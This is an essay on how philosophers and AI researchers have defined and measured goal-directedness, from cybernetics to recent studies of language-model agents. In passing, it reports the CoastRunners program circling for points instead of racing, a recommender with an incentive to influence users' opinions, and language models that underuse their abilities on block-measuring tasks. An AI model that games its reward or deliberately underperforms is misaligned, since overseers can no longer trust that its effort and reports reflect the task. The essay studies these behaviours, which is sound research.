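The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the vagueness was fatal. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behavior as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a still object would then exhibit behavior whenever other things moved around it. He also described negative feedback without using the word "goal", as a process in which the effects of an object's activity act back on the object and oppose that activity. If feedback is only this, something else has to identify the goal, and Taylor suspected that people were tacitly supplying their own purposes.

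In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper, including the claim that a system can reach a final condition. Taylor then gave his own account, in which purposeful behavior requires a desire for something and a belief that the behavior will help to bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. This account probably fits ordinary usage better than the feedback account, but it defines purpose using two other mental concepts, and the feedback account was attractive because it avoided them.

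A more specific problem is that people and animals can pursue things that don't exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a goal as a certain relation to another object or event, and said that signals from the goal have to guide the behavior at some point. But an alchemist can spend his life looking for the philosopher's stone, which can't send signals because it doesn't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler made this a central objection in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), with the example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse inside.

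A thermostat suggests a partial answer. It compares its reading with a setting stored inside it, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees needs no signal from an object at that temperature, and it works even if the room never gets that warm. We could say that the cat also has an inner state, one that stands for catching a mouse. The cat could then have the goal without there being a mouse, but we would again have to explain what makes an inner state stand for one thing and not another.

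### One end by many routes

Two British writers tried to define goals by a pattern of behavior without relying on feedback. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), started from the coordination between a system and its surroundings. In the anti-aircraft example, the aircraft's position when the gunner sights it affects both where it will be 20 seconds later and where he points the gun. If the aircraft had been a kilometer farther east, its later position and the gunner's aim point would both have shifted by a kilometer, and the shell would still have hit. In what Sommerhoff called directive correlation, an earlier event influences both the response and the circumstances, and the two stay matched in a way that produces the outcome over a range of variations in that event. A gun bolted in one position may hit an aircraft by luck, but it doesn't show directive correlation, because its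 aim wouldn't have shifted if the aircraft had been elsewhere.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite placed more emphasis on the variety of conditions under which a system would reach a given end. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), he called a system's behavior plastic if there are several such conditions, so that it can reach the end by different causal routes. A cat that would reach its food through the window, the door or the cellar has more plastic behavior than one that can use only the door.

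Braithwaite's account also covers a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat won't catch a mouse today, but it would under many other conditions, all of which include a mouse. Scheffler objected that this solution allows too much. The crouching cat would also get cream if someone put a bowl of it nearby, yet we don't say that it is crouching there to get cream. If we can imagine adding a mouse, we need a reason not to add cream, and "because the cat is after a mouse" assumes what we were trying to define.

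The American philosopher Ernest Nagel, who discussed the problem in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in lectures in 1977, worried about a different kind of false positive. Many ordinary physical objects settle into the same state from different starting points. He therefore required that the variables controlling the outcome be independent, meaning that any value of one could, within limits, occur with any value of the others. His main example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 percent. If there is too much, the kidneys remove some, and if there is too little, the muscles release some. The kidneys' activity at a given moment doesn't by itself determine the muscles' activity, and coordinating the two takes a working body.

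### A marble and a thermostat

Two small systems show how these requirements differ. A marble lies at the bottom of a bowl, and after any push too weak to carry it over the rim, it eventually comes to rest at the bottom again. A thermostat set to 20 degrees controls a heater that can keep a room up to 25 degrees warmer than the air outside, so it can restore the room's temperature when the outside air is between −5 and 20 degrees. When it is −10 outside, the room gets no warmer than 15, and when it is 30 outside, the heater cannot cool the room.

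| Requirement | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat with its heater |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to one condition after a range of disturbances | Yes | Yes |
| Can get there by different routes (Braithwaite) | Yes | Yes |
| The size or direction of the error affects the correction | Yes | Yes |
| Supplies the energy for the correction | No | Yes |
| The controlling variables are independent (Nagel) | No, for position and force | Yes |

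The marble has a goal by the first three requirements. Even the requirement about error doesn't exclude it, because near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force pulling the marble back is roughly proportional to its distance from the center.

The fourth requirement comes from Rosenblueth and colleagues, who held that purposeful behavior must be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy in its output. This excludes the marble, which rolls back using energy from the push, but not the heater, which burns its own fuel. The reason for excluding the marble seems to have little to do with goals, though. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird controls energy that stays outside it, so by their definition a vulture soaring toward a carcass is not behaving purposefully. By the same reasoning, a thermostat considered apart from its heater is passive,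 since it only switches the heater on and off.

Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent is more relevant. If we cut a wire, a heater can be on in a room at 25 degrees or off in a room at 15, so its usual match with the temperature depends on how someone connected the parts. A marble three centimeters up the side of a bowl has no such connection to cut, because the slope and gravity fix the force on it. But the marble can pass any point slowly or quickly, so its speed is independent of its position, and both affect whether it gets back to the bottom. With those two variables, the marble meets the requirement. A defender of Nagel can say that the force does the correcting and the speed doesn't, but then we have to identify the part that does the correcting before we can apply his test.

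Engineers kept most of this account but dropped the claim that it explains purpose. They still design a controller around a set value, an error and a correction, and they can calculate whether the corrections will die down or grow. They also state explicitly which conditions the controller must handle. For example, a specification might require an autopilot to stay within 20 meters of its set altitude in gusts of up to 15 meters per second. The customer chooses both the altitude and the range of gusts, so engineers don't have to ask which gusts matter for whether the autopilot has a goal.

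By 1970, philosophical critics and defenders of the 1943 paper had largely accepted the idea of feedback. They disagreed about whether to call it teleological and whether outward behavior was enough to define it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* attributes scientists' later willingness to use the word "teleology" to the word's ambiguity, not to a change of mind about causes. Meanwhile, many philosophers gave up on defining goals by behavior and tried to define them by selection history instead.

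### A target, a basin and a disturbance

Flint's *The ground of optimization* revived the older approach in 2020. It defines an optimizing system as one that keeps moving toward a small set of target configurations despite disturbances. The basin of attraction is the larger set of starting configurations from which the system does this. For example, a building site together with its builders is an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back.

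The essay's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It holds an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.004x(x² − 2).

The program changes an estimate of 1 to 1.004, and the estimate then rises slowly toward 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate falls slowly toward the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

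The essay says that any starting number will do, but the program as written doesn't work that way. Starting from −1, it settles at −1.414. From 0, it never moves. From 100, it jumps to about −3,899 and then gets farther away with every step. The basin for the right answer includes every number from just above 0 to about 15.8. The essay can be wrong about this because the extent of a basin is a matter of fact, which we can work out once we have specified the system, the target and the part we will disturb.

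The choice of target is less constrained, because the definition doesn't specify which targets to consider. According to the essay, a satellite isn't an optimizing system because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle cap that keeps water molecules in a bottle isn't one either, because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. The essay also excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table, because moving one ball changes where they all end up. But if the target is "all the balls at rest", the balls reach it from almost any start and after almost any nudge, so the table seems to qualify.

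The marble qualifies, since the essay uses a ball in a valley as one of its examples and treats optimization as a matter of degree. A robot that wants the ball at the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it, so the valley with the robot is robust to more disturbances than the valley alone. *Defining optimization* also counts simple systems that settle into one state, but calls them "boring" optimization because people are mostly interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive.

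Adding a requirement that the essay calls retargetability would exclude the marble. A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target that it pursues just as robustly. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley instead, and turning a dial gives a thermostat a new target temperature. No tiny change will make the marble settle halfway up the side of its bowl. This requirement seems better than the one about energy because people care whether they can change a system's goal without rebuilding the system. Its weakness is the word "tiny". If the bowl sits on a delicate pivot, a light tap can tilt it and give the marble a new resting place.

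The definition also deliberately leaves open which part of a system has the goal. Daniel Filan had asked whether a man's liver is an optimizer for making money, since he would stop earning without it. The essay answers that the man and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there may be no fact about which part optimizes. A tree, for instance, grows back after someone cuts it down to the stump, but it doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. That may be right about trees, but someone worried about a particular AI program wants to know whether the program itself has the goal.

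### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper criticizes Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices because it uses only a system's actual behavior, which could make the rock look like an agent by accident.

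Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It goes where it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will do the same if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four.

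Another experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means to it. The experimenter hands out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues present an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

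The algorithm finds a decision if the model includes the goal or a step toward it, that variable matters enough to shape the agent's behavior, the experimenter can make changes that alter the best policy, and the agent can respond to those changes. Under these conditions, it may also find decisions where there are none. To prove that it gets everything right, Kenton and colleagues need stronger assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best available policy and never switches between equally good ones for no reason.

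The algorithm can help check whether a design removes an unwanted incentive. Some researchers proposed that a system recommending articles or videos should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to the recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By their test, the system is therefore still influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

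The thermostat is a hard case for this definition. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by trial and error, because the program's policy is fixed once training ends and only the training process would adapt. They regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

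The CoastRunners program could meet one of the two modern definitions but not the other. Suppose it chases the objects that give points wherever we put them, so that the game and the program together form an optimizing system. If we then change the rules so that the same objects take points away, a program with a fixed policy will probably keep chasing them. It would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, even though it passed the test at the beginning of this section.

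A small change can also turn a thermostat into an agent. We could add a part that checks whether the room got warmer after the machine came on, and reverses the switch if it didn't. The new thermostat adapts when we swap the heater for a cooler, but not when we move the machine to another room or make it respond to sound instead of electricity. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. A language model is a more serious case. Its parameters may be fixed, but it can read in its instructions that two buttons have changed places, and press the other one. Whether it counts as an agent depends on how many such changes it has to cope with, and the definition sets no number.

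### Unlimited tape and full information

If relying on imaginary conditions made a concept impossible to define, computability would be impossible to define too. A Turing machine has unlimited tape, takes as long as it needs and never makes a mistake. No physical machine meets these conditions, but hardly anyone objects to defining computability with a Turing machine.

Extra tape doesn't change a machine's answers. A machine that needs 5,000 squares to add two 1,000-digit numbers gets the same sum with a million squares or with unlimited tape. Every computation that finishes takes a finite number of steps and uses a finite amount of tape, so for each answer some finite machine would have been enough. Assuming unlimited tape saves us from having to say how much is needed. The assumption also makes Turing's negative result stronger, because if no machine with unlimited tape can do what Hilbert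 asked for, no real computer can either.

Freedom from error is a bigger assumption. Turing could stipulate it because his machines are mathematical objects, and the table of instructions determines what each one does next. We can't stipulate it for a physical calculator or a person because, as Kripke argued, we can't exclude their mistakes without first knowing what counts as a mistake.

Some idealizations about goals are like a Turing machine's unlimited tape, in that we can relax them a little and check that the result stays the same. A perfect measurement of the policy of Kenton and colleagues' mouse would take infinitely many trials. But if the mouse tries each side 20 times, it will on average find the cheese 14 times on the better side and 6 times on the other, and more trials make the difference clearer. Similarly, Flint's systems all eventually run out of power and decay. Flint suggests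 either assuming a power supply or considering only a limited period, and the choice makes no difference for a house that takes six months to build.

The assumption that agents always choose the best policy is different, because people and animals often don't, and we can't remove their errors without knowing what they were aiming at. Ngo's doubt that perfect rationality has a well-defined meaning applies here too.

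Philosophers have proposed that what is good for someone is what they would want if they were fully informed. Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want clear fluids. This idealization seems harmless because it keeps Lonnie's wish to feel better, adds one missing fact, and gives an answer that more facts about dehydration are unlikely to reverse.

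Full information differs from extra tape because a machine with enough tape reaches its answer for good, while nothing guarantees that a person who keeps learning facts will ever stop changing her mind. A woman deciding whether to take a job might want it when she hears about the salary, not want it when she hears about the manager, and want it again when she learns that the manager is leaving. She might also reach a different decision if she learned the same facts in a different order. David Sobel argued in 1994 that some facts can't even be combined in one mind. To know what it is like to live as an Amish farmer who has never known another way of life, she would have to be ignorant of the alternatives she is supposed to be comparing it with.

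It is also unclear whether the fully informed person is still her. Adding a lifetime's worth of facts and experiences to a person changes what she cares about, whereas adding tape to a Turing machine doesn't change its instructions. The proposal contains no rule for separating the changes that reveal her goals from those that replace them. We could write such a rule, for example by allowing only information that corrects a false belief about means, as in Lonnie's case. That would make the idealization more precise, but we would have to know her ends in advance.

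Researchers can create some of these conditions for software. Kenton and colleagues note that their experiments are most practical where trials take few resources, as in simulations. A researcher can copy an AI program, give each copy the same facts in a different order, and see whether the copies end up pursuing the same thing. If they do, and more facts make no difference, "what it would want if it knew more" has a fairly definite answer for that program over that range of facts. If the copies pursue different things, the phrase doesn't pick out a single goal, and a more exact definition of "fully informed" would only select one of the answers.

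## Whether independent definitions and measures of goals agree

If the CoastRunners program keeps pursuing objects that now reduce its score, it can be part of an optimizing system by Flint's definition without being an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. By contrast, the accepted definitions of computability agree on which functions are computable, although they began from quite different ideas. If goals are a similar kind of concept, independent definitions should pick out the same systems, or at least rank them in the same order.

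Independence matters because measures that share assumptions can agree for that reason alone. Recent measures of goal-directedness aren't very independent. Several draw on Dennett's intentional stance, and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind co-wrote three of the most relevant papers. Agreement among them would therefore be weaker evidence than the agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions of computability, but we also can't dismiss their disagreements as misunderstandings between distant fields.

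### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea about goals and prediction into a score. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it chooses at random.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. A mouse that wants cheese needn't be perfect, so the method considers every level of success and assumes that the mouse's behavior is otherwise as random as possible. The level that fits best here predicts a move toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a prediction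 of 0.5 each way. In bits, that is

(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, because assuming a goal doesn't improve predictions of its moves. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one two-way choice. Over ten such choices it would score 10 bits, since a longer task provides more evidence that the mouse isn't finding cheese by accident.

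A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave out the sign for simplicity.

The score also depends on which variables we use to define the goal. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the top score for the goal of making exactly the movements it makes, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little.

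### How fully a system uses its abilities

A weak chess player who tries hard may lose more games than a strong one who doesn't care, so success is a poor guide to how much someone wants to win. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this objection to earlier measures, including the one that Everitt had helped MacDermott to design. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

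(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

In March and April 2025, they tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimeters high. Each measurement was typically off by 10 percent, but a model could measure a block repeatedly. For an 8-centimeter block, a single measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimeters, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2 centimeters.

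To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers 17.4, and the model's actual towers 16.8. The model's score is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.75.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then used the inaccurate figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

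The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, some of which also tested planning and the ability to carry out a plan despite distractions. The order was similar for how persistently a model rebuilt a tower after it fell, except for the Gemini models, and for how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is the sort of agreement we are looking for, but one team designed all these measures, and all of them concern behavior in the same simulated world. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so the definition is now more interesting than the rankings.

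We can compare this ability score with MacDermott and colleagues' prediction score by applying both to the mouse. Performance is the mouse's chance of getting the cheese, which is 50 percent if it moves randomly.

| Mouse | Prediction score (bits) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, though it could find the cheese every time | 0 | 0 |
| Gets the cheese 80 percent of the time, though it could find it every time | 0.28 | 0.6 |
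| Gets the cheese 80 percent of the time, the most its weak sense of smell allows | 0.28 | 1 |
| Always gets the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 1 | −1 |

The two scores agree about the random mouse and the perfect one, as almost any measures would. They disagree about the mouse with the weak sense of smell and the one that runs away, but both disagreements can be fixed. If we model the mouse with the weak sense of smell as responding to what it smells instead of to where the cheese is, its prediction score rises to 1. If we add the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues left out, the fleeing mouse scores −1 on both measures. The two scores then put all five mice in the same order.

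### Looking inside the network

Everitt and colleagues still had to infer the models' abilities from behavior. Other researchers look for signs of goal-directedness in a network's internal activity.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, count a policy as goal-directed if we would be more likely to arrive at it by first picking a goal than by picking actions at random. Suppose we flip a coin. If it lands heads, we choose a random reward function and find a policy that scores nearly as high as possible on it; if tails, we choose a random policy. We then train a classifier to predict from the policy how the coin landed. If the classifier assigns heads a probability of 80 percent, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

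They tried this on 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions each. The policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to pass through states with many exits and tended not to stay in one state forever. We would expect both of a system that is looking for something.

Xu and Rivera also wanted to distinguish policies that suit a few scattered rewards from those that suit rewards everywhere, because a system with few rewards has to look further ahead. As a rough equivalent for language models, they trained versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and another from only one token per text. A classifier learned to use the models' internal activity to tell the two versions apart. It also worked on versions trained on a different set of problems, and it placed a version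 trained on ten tokens per text between the other two.

The connection with goals is weak. A model that learns from one token per text gets much less feedback, and the classifier may have detected this difference instead of a tendency to look ahead. In the small artificial worlds, where the definition applies exactly, Xu and Rivera could distinguish goal-directed policies from random ones, but their classifiers weren't good enough to distinguish few rewards from many. Further tests in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive.

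In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied behavioral and internal measures to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it text maps of 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on familiar layouts.

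They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without a door the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67 percent of attempts. It reached the goal in 71 percent of attempts, compared with 76 percent in an identical grid without a key.

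Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from the network, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This helps with the pizza drone problem, because if a move is wrong for the real grid but right for the map inside the network, we can attribute the error to the map rather than the goal.

In this experiment, the behavior and the internal activity are consistent with each other. But the researchers had put the goal in the prompt, so they knew what to look for. A network could also represent the goal square without trying to reach it, as a referee keeps track of the ball without trying to score. And we would still need a way to decide whether the useless key was a distraction or a second goal.

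### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use a series of examples in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* to defend their claim that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They describe some of these as technical problems that would be easy to fix. For example, if a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every way of moving is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every mouse does equally well at the goal of reaching it.

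MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system can score above 0 for an outcome it doesn't affect, so their score is 0 in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get without cheese, and that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how we model the black hole. But 0 seems a reasonable score for a situation that gives us no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases. The actual, random and best possible performances are all equal here, so the formula in that method divides zero by zero, and we can read the undefined result as a lack of evidence too.

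Their objection about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want this particular cheese, any cheese, or any food. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. All these goals predict the same moves in the grid, so each scores 1 bit. An experimenter can separate some of them, for instance by offering a different cheese, but finer distinctions always remain untested.

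One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. They calculated the best policies for reaching a target area in a windy 4-by-10 grid, then enlarged the area. The score for the true goal fell as the area grew, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident, but the highest score for any goal stayed high. The best policy headed for the nearest squares of the target, so it looked like the policy of a system that wanted only those squares. More data from the same grid wouldn't correct this, because the policy does go to the nearest squares. The objection therefore applies mainly to measures of which goal a system has, since a mouse that wants this cheese is as goal-directed as a mouse that wants any cheese.

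Suppose two mice are competing for one piece of cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The first mouse's best response depends on what the second wants and believes, including what it believes about the first. MacDermott and colleagues' method doesn't cover this case, because it treats everything except one agent as a fixed environment.

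Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of moves. If each mouse makes ten moves in any of four directions, there are about a million sequences for one mouse and a trillion for the pair. Being hard to calculate doesn't make the concept vague. "Best move" has an exact definition in chess, even though nobody can calculate it in most positions. The conceptual difficulty is that games often have several stable outcomes, so we have to assume how the mice reason and whether they are cooperating before we can work out what a goal-directed mouse would do.

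Rajcic and Søgaard also object to internal measures. Two networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, so a pattern that indicates the goal in one may not appear in the other. A mouse may also be searching for cheese even though its brain represents only "something yellow", in which case its goal depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals leave a recognizable trace in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and had classifiers guess each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, although they admit that the classifiers may have been unsuitable. Sorting points into two groups is also not much like pursuing a goal. Arghal and colleagues,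 who looked at a network's activity rather than its weights, did find the location of the goal.

### From meeting goals to having a model

Mathematicians proved that the definitions of computability agree, which is much stronger than finding similar scores on a set of examples. For goals, we might hope for a proof that a definition based on behavior and one based on internal structure cover the same systems.

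Richens and Everitt, with David Abel, proved a result of roughly this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). As Levine explains it, any agent that can handle a wide enough range of goals, including ones with many steps, must contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions. "Contain" here means we can work out the model from the agent's policy alone.

As with the doctor who chose between two treatments, we look for the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot is about to push a sticky door 100 times. We let it choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most 60 times or more than 60 times, then repeat the offer with other numbers. If the robot is good at meeting goals and switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, it is acting as if the door opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

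More pushes would let us estimate the probability more precisely. In the theorem, the possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the goal, so quadrupling the steps halves the error. According to Levine, this holds even for agents that usually fail. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the work to environments that agents can only partly observe.

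This implication holds in only one direction. A good weather program contains a model of the atmosphere but doesn't try to bring about any particular weather. The theorem also links an agent's competence to its beliefs, not to goals of its own. The researcher supplies each goal, just as we did for the robot, so we don't learn what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it one.

We also can't infer much about internal structure from the theorem. *General agents contain world models* argues that a network's activity must encode the model because that activity determines the policy. But an enormous table listing a suitable action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem too, and it would contain no separate map of the environment.

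It may be possible to prove something in the other direction. An accurate model and a good method for searching it are together enough to meet many goals. A suitable converse would give us two equivalent definitions of an agent that is good at pursuing whatever goal we give it. We could then say exactly what the CoastRunners program would need to race well on request, but we still couldn't say whether it had been aiming at points when it went around in circles.

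### Why the definitions disagree

Some definitions disagree because they measure different things. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, think that being autonomous and goal-directed isn't enough for agency. They also require an agent to act rationally on beliefs and desires and to have reasons that an observer can trace. They measure agency by empowerment, which here means how much a system's actions could affect what it expects to observe. A mouse that expects to see one thing on the left and another on the right has 1 bit of empowerment, even if it moves at random and scores 0 on both measures in the table.

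Kosoy has proposed a measure that depends on how difficult the goal is. In Xu and Rivera's summary, we take the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system by some utility function, and subtract the length of a description of that function. The score is the largest difference that any utility function gives. A good Go program would probably score highly, because the aim of Go has a short description but is hard to achieve. The mouse that always gets the cheese would score close to zero, because "go where the cheese is" is about as short as "get the cheese".

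Accidental success, effort, influence and difficulty are different things, and a researcher may want to measure any of them. Carnap concluded that "probability" stood for two concepts, and "goal-directed" may likewise stand for several, each with a good definition.

Other disagreements suggest that the definitions are immature. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sorts systems into three classes and reserves agency for the highest, in which a system's own activity changes how it processes information. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in the lowest class but "bang-bang" thermostats in the middle one, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for control that switches fully on or fully off. Neither kind counts as an agent, but the paper needs to explain why they belong in different classes.

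Early definitions of computability had faults too, but Ackermann's function was a clear counterexample because everyone agreed that a person could calculate it. Researchers who study goals have no equally uncontroversial case between random behavior and obvious planning. When a definition excludes the thermostat, some count this as a mistake and others as a success.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the definitions disagree because there is no underlying property for them to describe, only models that fit a system more or less well. The windy grid case supports them on which goal a system has. There is too little evidence to tell whether they are right about how goal-directed a system is, because most of these measures have had only small trials on different systems. Everitt and colleagues think their measure needs testing on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. A similar test could compare measures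 of a single aspect, such as effort, developed by separate teams, some using behavior and others internal activity. If those measures still ranked the same systems differently after several rounds of revision, immature definitions would be a much less plausible explanation for the disagreement.
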